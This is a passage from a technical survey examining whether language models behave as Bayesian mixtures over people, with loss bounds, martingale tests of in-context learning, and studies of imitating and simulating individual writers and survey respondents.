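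Each training sequence comes from a new artificial "language", a random causal model with 8 to 32 nodes. Each node holds a number between −1 and 1. At every step, a node recomputes its number from the previous values of two to eight nodes, using a randomly drawn equation, and adds a little noise. The next byte has one bit for each of the first eight nodes, set by whether that node's number is in the upper or lower half of its range. A few nodes update only every second, fourth or even 64th step, so the sequence has long-range dependencies, as real text does.

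Since no language recurs, the network cannot reduce its loss by memorising one. It can do so only by inferring from the start of a sequence what kind of causal model is producing that sequence. The training sequences grew in six stages from about a thousand bytes to about a million.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then fixed the parameters and gave the network Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, using 32 passages of about a million bytes for each language. Guessing uniformly among all byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. By the end of the passages, the network's loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. Part of the variation comes from the encoding, which uses one byte for most English letters but three for a Chinese character.

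They also compared the network with three general-purpose compressors on other kinds of data. The bigram model predicts each byte from the one before it, gzip exploits repeated strings, and PPMd predicts from longer stretches of recent data. The figures are average bits per byte over passages of about half a million bytes, so lower is better:

| Data | Prior-Fitted Language Model | PPMd | gzip | Bigram |
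|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 2.36 |
| Source code | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 3.76 |
| DNA | 1.94 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Music | 2.63 | 2.99 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Proteins | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.21 |
| Speech | 4.18 | 4.90 | 6.35 | 5.32 |

The network has the lowest loss in every row, although its lead on DNA is small. On a sequence of ones and zeros that marks the prime numbers, its loss fell to 0.28 bits per symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only how common primes are at that point. On the binary digits of π, its loss stayed at one bit per symbol, no better than guessing.

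These results are strong evidence that a network can learn to predict an unfamiliar source from context alone. The network had no earlier exposure to English, so such exposure cannot explain the falling loss. However, real text did influence the design, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the prior's settings according to how well training transferred to natural language.

A network can learn a source from context even if the source has no useful prior weight, which matters for an imitator. The noise in the causal models gives every byte sequence some probability, but dominance requires much more. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich report that even after a million bytes, the network predicts Wikipedia worse than modern language models do.

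We calculate that if such a shortfall averaged only 0.1 bits per byte, it would add up to 100,000 bits over a million bytes. An exact mixture with the same predictions would then give the better predictor a prior weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The network may do well because some causal models share many of the statistics of English, but the bound keeps growing with more data because the match is only approximate. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, far more than most demonstrators could supply.

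### Recovering the prior from a trained network

A designer knows the prior used to sample the training tasks, but the network may have learned a different one. Aswadi and colleagues study this possibility in Bayes-filtered transformers, their name for transformers trained on sequences from randomly drawn tasks. They recover a network's prior using predictive Monte Carlo. Starting from an empty input, the network generates a long sequence, drawing each symbol from its own predictions. They then estimate the task from the finished sequence. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the network's prior, and starting from a prompt instead gives a sample from its posterior.

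In their simplest example, each task is a coin whose probability of landing on one is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The share of ones in a long generated sequence estimates that probability. When sequences were generated from an empty input, the shares closely followed the uniform prior. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, they closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18.

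The method relies on de Finetti's theorem. If reordering the symbols of an infinite sequence never changes its probability, the sequence behaves as if a source were drawn at random and every symbol were then drawn independently from that source. The long-run frequencies identify the source, so only one mixture of such sources fits the network's predictions. This removes the ambiguity in the earlier example of two yes-or-no answers, where several lists of people fitted the same distribution. A similar theorem covers Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Neither theorem covers conversation, because what a person says can depend on everything said so far.

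Aswadi and colleagues tested the method on three families of tasks with known exact answers: drawing balls of 12 kinds from an urn, linear regression with eight coefficients, and Markov chains with ten states. In each family, they drew a list of tasks from a continuous population and trained a network only on that list. The recovered prior matched the list when it had eight tasks, or four for Markov chains. After a prompt from a listed task, the recovered posterior also matched the exact one, though less clearly for Markov chains.

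The result of one regression test remains unexplained. After a prompt from a task outside the list, the recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior for the list nor the one for the whole population. The network itself may have followed neither posterior, or the method's conditions may not have held. Those conditions hold for an exact posterior predictive, but nobody has verified them for a real trained transformer, and attempts with TabPFN were inconclusive because they needed so much sampling. Nobody knows whether the method transfers to large language models, and even if it does, random generation would almost never produce a person with a tiny weight.

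Their results with longer lists weaken the claim that a designer knows each component's weight. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved away from the list and towards the continuous population. Raventós and colleagues had already seen the same shift in regression networks' predictions. An exact Bayesian with the training prior would have kept to the list. A network trained on many thousands of people might likewise learn what people in general are like, and we could then infer little about the network from the individual weights in the sampler. Longer training can partly reverse the effect. With 32 tasks, the regression and urn networks first resembled the population and later moved towards the list.

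### Nagler's account without a prior

Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, accepts the loss identity but doubts that it explains how these networks behave. The first version of TabPFN was trained on datasets of up to 1,023 examples, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. The identity applies only to the dataset sizes used in training, and Nagler sees no reason to expect the network to follow the posterior predictive of any prior on larger datasets.

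He proposes that a prior-fitted network is an ordinary statistical procedure with many settings that training has tuned in advance. One of his examples is a procedure that predicts the label at a point by averaging the labels of all data points within a distance θ. Training would choose the θ that works best on datasets from the prior. This procedure improves with more data because an average over more data points is less noisy, even though it doesn't update a posterior. On this reading, the prior is just the collection of tasks the designer wants the network to perform well on.

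To explain the improvement, Nagler divides the error into variance (how much predictions change from one dataset to another) and bias (the error left after averaging over datasets). The variance vanishes if each example matters less and less as the dataset grows, and he proves that this holds for a one-layer transformer whatever its parameters. The bias vanishes across a rich set of problems only if the predictor relies on examples ever closer to the point being predicted, which standard transformers don't do.

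He checked both predictions by running TabPFN on 500 simulated datasets. Its variance kept falling in proportion to the number of examples, while its bias fell until about 1,000 examples and then levelled off. When he gave the network only the examples nearest to each point, the bias went on falling.

Within the training sizes, the two accounts are compatible, since a well-tuned procedure can also be a good approximation to the posterior predictive. Outside them, the simulation supports Nagler's account. A dominance bound requires the total excess loss to stay finite, but a bias that never vanishes adds to it at every step. Nagler's proofs concern independent examples, so they don't show how a network would handle one person's long transcript. The practical lesson is to train on sequences at least as long as those the imitator will be given.

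### What a prior over demonstrators would require

None of these works builds a prior over real people. Aswadi and colleagues suggest building a small artificial version by training a Bayes-filtered transformer on a mixture of behavioural personas, to study how harmful examples shift weight among the personas.

A full version would need a sampler that draws a person and then answers any question as that person would, consistently throughout a conversation. A short program can sample curves or causal models, but nobody knows how to write one that samples people. A designer could have an existing language model play personas instead. The designer would then know how often each persona appears, but the personas would be only as lifelike as the model could make them, and they might not include a real demonstrator.

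The designer would also have to decide how widely to spread the weight. In the position paper, Müller and colleagues point out that the training effort on a task is proportional to its prior probability. A flat prior over eight billion people would add only 22.8 nats to the bound, but the model would get almost no training on each person. Müller and colleagues suggest drawing difficult tasks more often, which changes the prior unless the designer corrects for it in the loss.

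An ordinary prior-fitted network stores its prior in its parameters, so changing the prior means training again. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, avoid retraining by placing datasets from related tasks at the start of the input. With 20 such datasets of 50 examples each, their network's predictions in linear regression closely matched those of a Bayesian method that knew the correct family of priors, though the tasks had only eight coefficients. For an imitator, the related datasets might be transcripts from the demonstrator's colleagues, which would concentrate the prior on similar people.

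The most practical sampler may be an archive of real writing, from which the designer draws an author at random and then a passage by that author. With a million authors, each would have a weight of one in a million and a bound of 13.8 nats. But the archive contains only a finite sample of each author's writing, while the demonstrator's distribution μ has to cover questions that nobody has yet asked. Someone outside the archive has no weight in it. The network might still predict that person well by generalising from the other authors, but the designer would have to estimate the person's weight rather than set it, as with an ordinary language model.

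## The view that in-context learning is not Bayesian

Estimating a person's weight from a language model makes sense only if the model's predictions at least roughly follow Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this assumption in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and rejected it. They checked for a kind of consistency that every Bayesian learner shows on data whose order doesn't matter, which can be done without knowing the model's prior.

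### Exchangeable data and the martingale property

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. Repeated tosses of one coin are exchangeable even when the coin's bias is unknown, so heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. The tosses are not independent for someone still learning the bias, because early heads make later heads more likely, but the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains.

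A Bayesian mixture is exchangeable if each of its components produces independent examples, because each component's probability for a sequence is then a product, which doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Conversely, every infinite exchangeable sequence is such a mixture by de Finetti's theorem, which Aswadi and colleagues used to recover a network's prior. When a hidden source produces independent examples, a learner is therefore Bayesian about that source exactly when its predictions are exchangeable. Baker and colleagues note that the theorem applies to a transformer only if its own distribution over sequences is exchangeable.

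Nobody can check every reordering, so Falck and colleagues test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Given the data so far, the model must give a symbol the same probability at the next step as at any later step:

p(next symbol is z | data) = p(symbol k steps ahead is z | data)

To compute the right-hand side, the model samples continuations that fill in the steps in between, makes a prediction after each one, and averages the predictions. The sampled data carry no information about the source, so on average they should not change the prediction.

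The coin-tosser and the persona who always says yes, with equal prior weights, show how this works. After three yeses, the mixture gives yes a probability of 17/18. It then imagines a fourth answer. With probability 17/18 it imagines a yes, and its next prediction rises to 33/34. With probability 1/18 it imagines a no, which rules out the persona who always says yes, and its prediction falls to 1/2. The average is

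17/18 × 33/34 + 1/18 × 1/2 = 17/18

which is where it started. The same holds for any mixture of independent sources. Each source gives yes the same probability at every step, and the data so far fix the weights in the average, so the average is the same however far ahead the model looks.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions are not exchangeable, the forecast for patient 100 can depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 first. A learner that violates the martingale property is not Bayesian about exchangeable data, but one that satisfies it may still not be, since the property is weaker than exchangeability. Under the martingale property, a Bayesian's current belief should not predict the direction of the next update. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies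 this principle to reasoning by measuring how well a model's initial belief predicts the later change in that belief.

### Tests on language models

Falck and colleagues had each model continue a list of examples many times, then computed three statistics from the continuations. The first measures whether the average answer changes along the continuations. The second measures whether the relation between two answers depends on how far apart they are, which it should not for a Bayesian. For the third, they estimated the source from each continuation and measured how widely the estimates spread. This spread reflects the model's uncertainty about the source, and for a Bayesian it roughly halves when the number of examples quadruples.

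For comparison, they ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model and took the range that contained 95% of its results. The choice of prior hardly affected this range after 50 coin tosses, so a model outside it is unlikely to match any reasonable Bayesian. The six models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though GPT-4 took part in only some of the tests. The first two statistics gave these results:

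| Data | Examples shown | Steps imagined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly inside the range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | Frequent drift out of the range |
| Normally distributed numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All tested models outside except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, both outside |

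GPT-3.5 also deviated from the Bayesian answer in other versions of the test with normally distributed numbers. On the third statistic, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as examples were added. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came close to the Bayesian rate.

Drift on long continuations is weaker evidence than the failures on normally distributed numbers and on diagnoses, which appeared within 50 steps. Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short because a model with a small chance of error at each step will probably go wrong somewhere on a long path. With a 1% chance per step, the probability of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. On coin tosses, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the larger GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning explains this order. If so, that is another reason to use a base model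 as a prior over people.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test on newer models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers included in the input. Since there were only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probabilities from the network. On a common-sense question, Llama's average prediction drifted for about five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when they started the input with five answers from separate, ordinary queries.

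Kim and colleagues compare the early drift to the warm-up period of an MCMC run, after which the model reaches a coherent belief. Their accuracy figures make this reading doubtful for unaided runs. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the settled predictions of Llama-3.1-8B were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered each question once. With five ordinary answers in the input, the settled predictions also reached 78%. A model can therefore settle on a prediction much worse than its first one. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for Bayesian behaviour but don't prove it.

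*BayesBench* (2026) compares models' predictions with the exact answer on real coin tosses, shown one per turn for 100 turns. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half and larger models often became too confident. Overconfidence increases log loss more. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a predictor that gives heads 60% loses an extra 0.05 nats per toss, while one that gives heads 99% loses an extra 0.6.

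### Departures from the training prior

A network can also make coherent predictions from the wrong prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on lists of linear regression tasks, varying the length of the list while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed. Up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely followed that of an exact Bayesian predictor with the list as its prior, and the network could not solve new tasks.

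When trained on far more tasks, the network departed from this Bayesian answer and could solve tasks it had never seen. For the smaller networks, the change came at about 2,900 tasks. Above that number, training went much as it did with an unlimited supply of tasks. Raventós and colleagues argue that this departure makes new tasks learnable, because exact Bayesian inference with the training prior gives zero weight to every task outside the training set.

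Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two behaviours, memorising and generalising, in regression, classification and drawing balls from urns, and described both as Bayesian. A network that memorises predicts as a Bayesian would with a prior over only the training tasks, while one that generalises predicts as a Bayesian would with a prior over the whole population those tasks were drawn from. "Non-Bayesian" in Raventós and colleagues' title therefore means that the network's predictions don't follow from the prior over the training tasks.

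This redescription has content because the experimenters specified both candidate priors when they built the training data. It would explain nothing if anyone could choose the prior after seeing the results, since by de Finetti's theorem every exchangeable predictor is Bayesian for some prior. Which behaviour appears depends on the number of tasks and the length of training. Aswadi and colleagues found that longer training also moved networks trained on Markov chains back towards the list, with only eight tasks. They also found that comparing predictions can miss such shifts. In the urn networks, they could see the change with longer lists in the recovered posteriors, but not in a direct comparison of predictions at the prompt length they used.

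The shift makes the bound worse for a demonstrator on the list. With a list of 4,096 equally likely sources, the bound for each is 8.3 nats. If the network behaves as if sources came from a smooth population with eight parameters, Hutter's added term alone is about 20 nats after 1,000 steps, and it keeps growing. The shift helps a demonstrator who is not on the list, because the list gives no bound for that person.

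### Replies from simpler tests

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested whether a model updates its predictions according to Bayes' rule when it sees real data. Before seeing any tosses, all the models favoured heads. A sentence stating the coin's bias had little effect on base models, which usually gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Actual tosses had more effect. Three improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not fully correct them.

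In another test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 tosses and 25% for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian counting, which weights all tosses equally, adjusted too slowly to match the models. Multiplying the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new toss fit better. The fitted γ was 0.88 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which gives an effective memory of about eight tosses. Values for other models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. At 0.31, the latest toss makes up about 70% of the total count.

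Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most errors come from poor priors, though they don't claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Their result is compatible with Falck and colleagues' finding, since a learner that discounts older tosses is sensitive to order, so its predictions are not exchangeable. Discounting older tosses can still be Bayesian, because someone who thinks the coin may change should give recent tosses more weight, and in this test the coin did change.

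Small transformers can do much better when their training matches the test. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained them to eliminate hypotheses or track a changing hidden state. Each task had an exactly known posterior and too many possible cases for the transformers to memorise the answers. The transformers matched the exact posterior with an error of between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a bit, while networks of similar capacity without attention were worse by orders of magnitude. The failures in large language models therefore don't arise because transformers are unable to represent Bayesian updating.

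*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a transformer can do this for data that are not exchangeable. The sequences came from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on the last few. Part of the network, called an induction head, finds earlier places in the sequence that match the current context and counts what followed. A marker at the start of every sequence receives some attention at every step, which adds a constant to each count and so acts as a prior.

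For example, suppose there are three possible symbols and the current context has occurred three times before, always followed by A. Pure counting gives A a probability of 1. Adding one to each count gives A a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 2/3, which is the exact Bayesian answer under a uniform prior. When different contexts had independent priors of this kind, the trained networks matched the Bayesian predictor.

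### What order-sensitivity costs in log loss

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, but argue that the useful question is how much this failure increases log loss. On data drawn from a Bayesian mixture ξ, the increase is D(ξ‖q), the total divergence of the network q from the mixture, and sensitivity to order matters only through this total.

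They also isolate the part of the loss that comes from the order of the examples. Suppose someone runs the network on the same examples in many orders and averages its predictions. The Bayesian answer is the same for every order, so the expected loss with one random order equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative term, which is zero only if order has no effect on the predictions.

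On coin tosses, the excess loss after 256 examples was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 0.011 for the 14B version. Both figures include a safeguard that mixes in 1% of a uniform guess. Simple frequency counting would fit equally well after that many examples, so short lists were also tested. After four examples with four possible symbols, the 7B model's order-averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. This is good evidence that the model does more than count, because raw frequencies give any unseen symbol a probability of zero.

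Even a small loss per prediction matters when a bound covers all future predictions. At 0.020 bits per prediction, the loss reaches 20 bits after a thousand predictions, which is the whole bound for a demonstrator with a weight of 2⁻²⁰. The total may grow more slowly, since the error of the order-averaged predictions fell from 0.015 bits after 16 tosses to 0.002 after 256. Results on natural text are more mixed. On a multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders of the demonstrations reduced the loss by only 0.002 nats per question. When the models answered factual questions using 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over orders reduced the loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B, or about ten nats over a hundred tokens, and by 0.01 nats per token for Llama-3.1-8B.

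To find the cause of this sensitivity to order, Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses with and without positional encoding, which gives a network each token's position. Reordering the tosses measurably changed the predictions with each of four standard encodings, but only by rounding error when there was no encoding. A language model needs positional information because word order carries meaning, so some sensitivity to the order of examples is probably unavoidable in a model trained on ordinary text.

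### What the dispute costs the bound

The dominance inequality makes no assumptions about order or generated data, so a predictor can fail the martingale test and still satisfy the inequality. One example is an even mixture of ξ and a source whose share of yeses rises with every answer. The mixture's generated continuations drift, but it gives every sequence at least half the probability that ξ does, so the demonstrator's bound rises by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

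Passing the exchangeability test doesn't guarantee a bound either. A predictor that always gives yes and no equal probability is exchangeable, but if the demonstrator always says yes, the predictor loses 0.69 nats on every answer, so its total loss grows without limit.

The martingale test is the wrong one for a single person's behaviour, which is not exchangeable because its order matters. For example, people greet each other before they say goodbye. An exact Bayesian mixture over people would also fail the test. If it had identified someone who strictly alternates between yes and no, then after a yes it would give yes a probability of 0 at the next step and 1 at the step after that.

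*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites Falck and colleagues' finding in a warning about using language models in place of people in social research. The objection is strong when a researcher treats simulated respondents as a random sample, because their order should not matter. It is much weaker within one respondent's interview, where each answer may depend on earlier ones.

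The formula for the posterior weight also survives. For any predictor q, one can choose a starting number w and calculate w(h) = w μ(h)/q(h) after each history h. If q gives some probability to everything the demonstrator might do, the average of this number over q's own next symbols is

Σₓ q(x | h) × w μ(hx)/q(hx) = w(h) Σₓ μ(x | h) = w(h)

where hx is the history h followed by the symbol x. The calculated weight therefore never drifts on average, even if q is not a mixture and no belief about the demonstrator exists anywhere in it. If dominance holds with the starting number w, then ln(1/w(h)) also remains a valid bound on the loss after h.

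In an exact Bayesian mixture, the past excess loss and the bound on future excess loss add up to ln(1/w). If the cumulative excess loss levels off because the mixture has identified the demonstrator, its total therefore gives w, and almost no further loss will follow. A non-Bayesian network lacks this link between past and future loss. Its cumulative excess loss can level off for a thousand steps and then rise again, for instance because the early demonstrations no longer affect its predictions.

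We calculate that a predictor with Gupta and colleagues' forgetting factor, γ = 0.88, would lose about 0.03 nats per toss on a fair coin for as long as the tosses continued, because it discounts older tosses too quickly to estimate the bias precisely. It would lose more than 30 nats over 1,000 tosses and more than 300 over 10,000, while an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior over biases would lose 2.7 and 3.9 nats. If someone had assigned the fair coin a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in the forgetting predictor, the calculated w(h) would typically exceed 1 after roughly 400 tosses, which is impossible for a share of a mixture.

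The order of the demonstrations causes a similar problem. Suppose a demonstrator answers fifty unrelated questions and would have given the same answers in any order. Then μ(h) doesn't depend on the order, but q(h) may. If the network's total loss is three nats higher for one order than for another, the calculated value of ln(1/w(h)) is three nats lower for the order with the higher loss, although both transcripts contain the same evidence about the person. A weight estimated from the first fifty answers is therefore a forecast to check against the network's loss on the next fifty.

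## Whether a particular person is in the mixture at all

Estimating a person's weight assumes that the mixture has a component for that person. A model trained on the web has seen text by many kinds of people, but perhaps nothing by a particular retired electrician who never posts online. If he did post, the corpus might still hold too little of his writing for the network to learn more than what kind of person he is, or it might hold only writing from before his habits or beliefs changed.

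Realisability requires an exact match, so almost everyone is missing from the mixture. A component fails if it assigns probability 0.31 to an answer the person would give with probability 0.30. In practice, a useful bound therefore depends on how close the nearest components are to the person and how much weight they have.

### A bound for someone who is missing

We can derive such a bound from the same first step as dominance. Take any component ν with prior weight w. Whoever the demonstrator is, ξ(x) ≥ w ν(x) for every sequence x. Taking logarithms and subtracting both sides from ln μ(x) gives

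ln μ(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w) + [ ln μ(x) − ln ν(x) ]

Averaging over the demonstrator's sequences turns the bracket into a KL divergence:

D(μ‖ξ) ≤ ln(1/w) + D(μ‖ν)

The inequality holds for every component ν, so at any given length the best bound comes from the component with the smallest sum. If ν is the demonstrator, the last term is zero and the inequality reduces to the dominance bound. If the last term never exceeds a constant, the inequality gives Hutter's bound for a near match.

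The first term comes from having to pick out the persona, and the mixture incurs it only once. The second term grows for as long as the persona's predictions differ from the demonstrator's. Demonstrations reduce only the first term, because they can raise the persona's weight without correcting its errors.

A persona that gives zero probability to something the demonstrator might do has an infinite divergence and provides no bound. A designer can guard against this by reserving 1% of the weight for a component that predicts uniformly. This raises the bounds from the other components by 0.01 nats. On a question with four possible answers, the uniform component's excess loss is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

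### When a broad persona gives the better bound

Suppose a mixture contains a broad persona, such as a retired tradesman who writes short, dry messages. This persona has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, and its excess loss on the demonstrator's text averages 0.02 bits per token. The mixture also contains an exact match for the demonstrator, with a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. After n tokens, the broad persona gives a bound of 10 + 0.02n bits and the exact match gives 200 bits. These are equal at n = 190/0.02 = 9,500 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words. Although the broad persona is not the demonstrator, it gives the better bound for shorter texts.

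A real mixture would probably also have personas in between, so the table includes one with a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰ that errs by 0.005 bits per token. All figures are bounds in bits.

| Tokens | Broad persona | Closer persona | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 65 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 110 | 85 | 200 |
| 9,500 | 200 | 107.5 | 200 |
| 28,000 | 570 | 200 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 2,010 | 560 | 200 |

The closer persona gives the best bound between about 3,300 and 28,000 tokens, so the exact match starts to matter only after about 28,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words. For an imitator that will write a few letters, it hardly matters whether the demonstrator is in the mixture, as long as someone similar has a reasonable weight.

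If the mixture doesn't contain an exact match for the person, the bound keeps growing over a long deployment, and it limits the rate of errors instead of their total number. For a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation, an allowance of 0.02 bits per token lets the mixture indefinitely give that choice a probability of one half or less on one token in fifty, or about once every two sentences.

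A mixture also can't represent a person missing from it as a lasting blend of two personas, because its posterior weights express uncertainty about which persona is answering. Suppose one persona says yes 90% of the time and the other 10%, with equal starting weights, while the demonstrator says yes half the time. The mixture's first prediction is the average of the two personas, which is exactly right. But each answer then moves the weight towards one persona or the other, and over many answers the mixture loses about 0.51 nats per answer compared with keeping the average.

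### Fitting human writing in general

Nobody can compute D(μ‖ν) for a real person, because the person's own distribution is unknown. But researchers can measure a model's total log loss on what people wrote. The unavoidable part of that loss is the same for every model, so it cancels when two models are compared on the same text in the same context. The difference between their losses is therefore a difference in excess loss.

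Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, reports such losses in nats per token for base models and for the same models after assistant training:

| Human text | Model | Base | After assistant training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit replies | Mistral-Small-24B | 2.37 | 2.60 | 0.23 |
| Reddit replies | Qwen3-14B | 2.59 | 4.45 | 1.87 |
| Messages to chatbots | Mistral-Small-24B | 1.20 | 1.46 | 0.26 |
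| Messages to chatbots | Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 2.46 | 1.24 |

Even the smallest difference, 0.23 nats per token, is large relative to the bound. At that rate, the assistant version falls 139 nats behind after about 610 tokens, which equals the entire bound for an exact match with a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The comparison is slightly uneven because the assistant versions also received an instruction to continue as the user.

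The same data show why a model's loss on human text is a better guide than the gap between that loss and its loss on its own samples, a measure Kang and colleagues also used. On messages to chatbots, the gap is only 0.14 nats for the Mistral assistant and 0.79 for the base model. Judged by the gap, the assistant looks closer to people than the base model does, although the assistant predicts their messages worse.

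*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) supports the preference for base models with a different experiment. It trained models to play the user's side of a conversation, starting from either a base model or an assistant. Those that started from a base model had a lower loss on human messages and were better at ending a conversation and at revealing a request in stages, as people do. Both kinds stayed in the user's role about equally well.

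These losses are averages over many writers, each represented by a short exchange. A model can achieve a low average loss by predicting what the writers have in common, and still keep making the same errors about one of them, however much that person writes.

### Imitating everyday authors

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well language models imitate 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts. For each test, they gave a model five of a writer's texts and a summary of a sixth, and asked it to write the sixth in that writer's style. The baseline was the same task with only the summary. They judged the results with classifiers trained on the writers' real texts.

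One classifier ranked the candidate authors of each text. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the right author was among its top five, with Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash as the imitator:

| Genre | Candidate authors | Author's real texts | Imitation from five samples | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8 | 59.6 | 28.9 |
| Forums | 100 | 89.7 | 35.6 | 19.1 |
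| Blogs | 100 | 95.5 | 44.3 | 19.6 |

The news result is weak evidence of imitation, because the summary alone gives nearly the same result. Journalists cover distinct subjects, and the classifier uses subject as well as style. On blogs and forums, the samples clearly help, but the imitations remain far from the real texts. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, classified at least 99% of the real texts as human, compared with between 19% (blogs) and 54% (emails) of Gemini's imitations.

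In follow-up tests with three of the models, raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same subject as the target text made attribution worse: the top-five score on emails fell from 69% to 36%. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suggest that samples on a single subject hide the variety in an author's style.

If the mixture contained these authors, extra samples should have helped more, so the early plateau fits the view that the models identified only a type of author. But the experiment can't establish this. All six models were assistants, and much stronger models have appeared since. The models also ran at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable next token. Even a perfect copy of an author's distribution would produce unusually bland text at that setting, because people don't always choose their most probable word. A direct test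 would compare a model's log loss on the author's next real text with and without the samples.

### Simulating people from interviews

Models predict individuals' survey answers better when they have much richer material. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. A model then predicted each participant's answers to held-out questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

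Given only demographic facts, the model matched 60.4% of the participants' answers. An interview raised this to 69.4%, earlier survey answers to 69.3%, and both together to 72.8%. An open-weight model fine-tuned on other participants' data, including their answers to the same questions, reached 75.2%. When the participants took the survey again after two weeks, they repeated 79.5% of their answers.

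Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported the study's original headline result, that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Predictions from demographic facts alone score 76% by the same measure, so most of that figure requires no knowledge of the individual beyond demographics. A predictor can also exceed the retest score of 79.5%. For example, someone who independently answers yes with probability 0.8 on each occasion agrees with themselves 68% of the time, but a predictor that always says yes is right 80% of the time. A simulation could therefore equal the retest score and still miss much of what is predictable about a person.

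Two later works are more sceptical about simulating individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five distortions in "digital twins", models prompted with a real person's earlier survey answers. Members of an existing panel took part in new, pre-registered studies, and their twins then took the same studies. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas do not make simulations faithful to individuals. A simulation can easily score well despite this failure. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a simulation that answers yes for everyone is 70% accurate without distinguishing anybody.

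### A finite dictionary of personas

A designer who writes out the list of personas doesn't have to guess what a language model contains. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, ICML, 2026) uses a mixture of 2,058 listed personas to predict survey answers. Each persona is based on a real American's answers to more than 500 questions. For every persona and every new question, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave a probability distribution over the four possible answers.

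The language model is not used again after that. Each answer from a new user updates the personas' weights by Bayes' rule. The updates are exact because the method assumes that a persona's answers are independent of one another. If the personas have equal prior weights, a user who was one of them would have a dominance bound of ln 2,058, or 7.6 nats, over the whole questionnaire.

Wang, Wu and Zeevi tested users who were in the dictionary and users who were not. They generated synthetic users from the personas, with equal prior weights. They also used 17,692 real respondents to a survey of values, after fitting the prior weights to about 70,000 others. The task was to predict each user's answers to five target questions after asking up to 86 others. The adaptive method picks each question based on the user's earlier answers, while the fixed method asks everyone the same ones. The baseline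 was psychometric tests, which estimate a few numerical traits from a person's answers. The figures are log losses in nats per target question, and uniform guessing gives a loss of 1.386.

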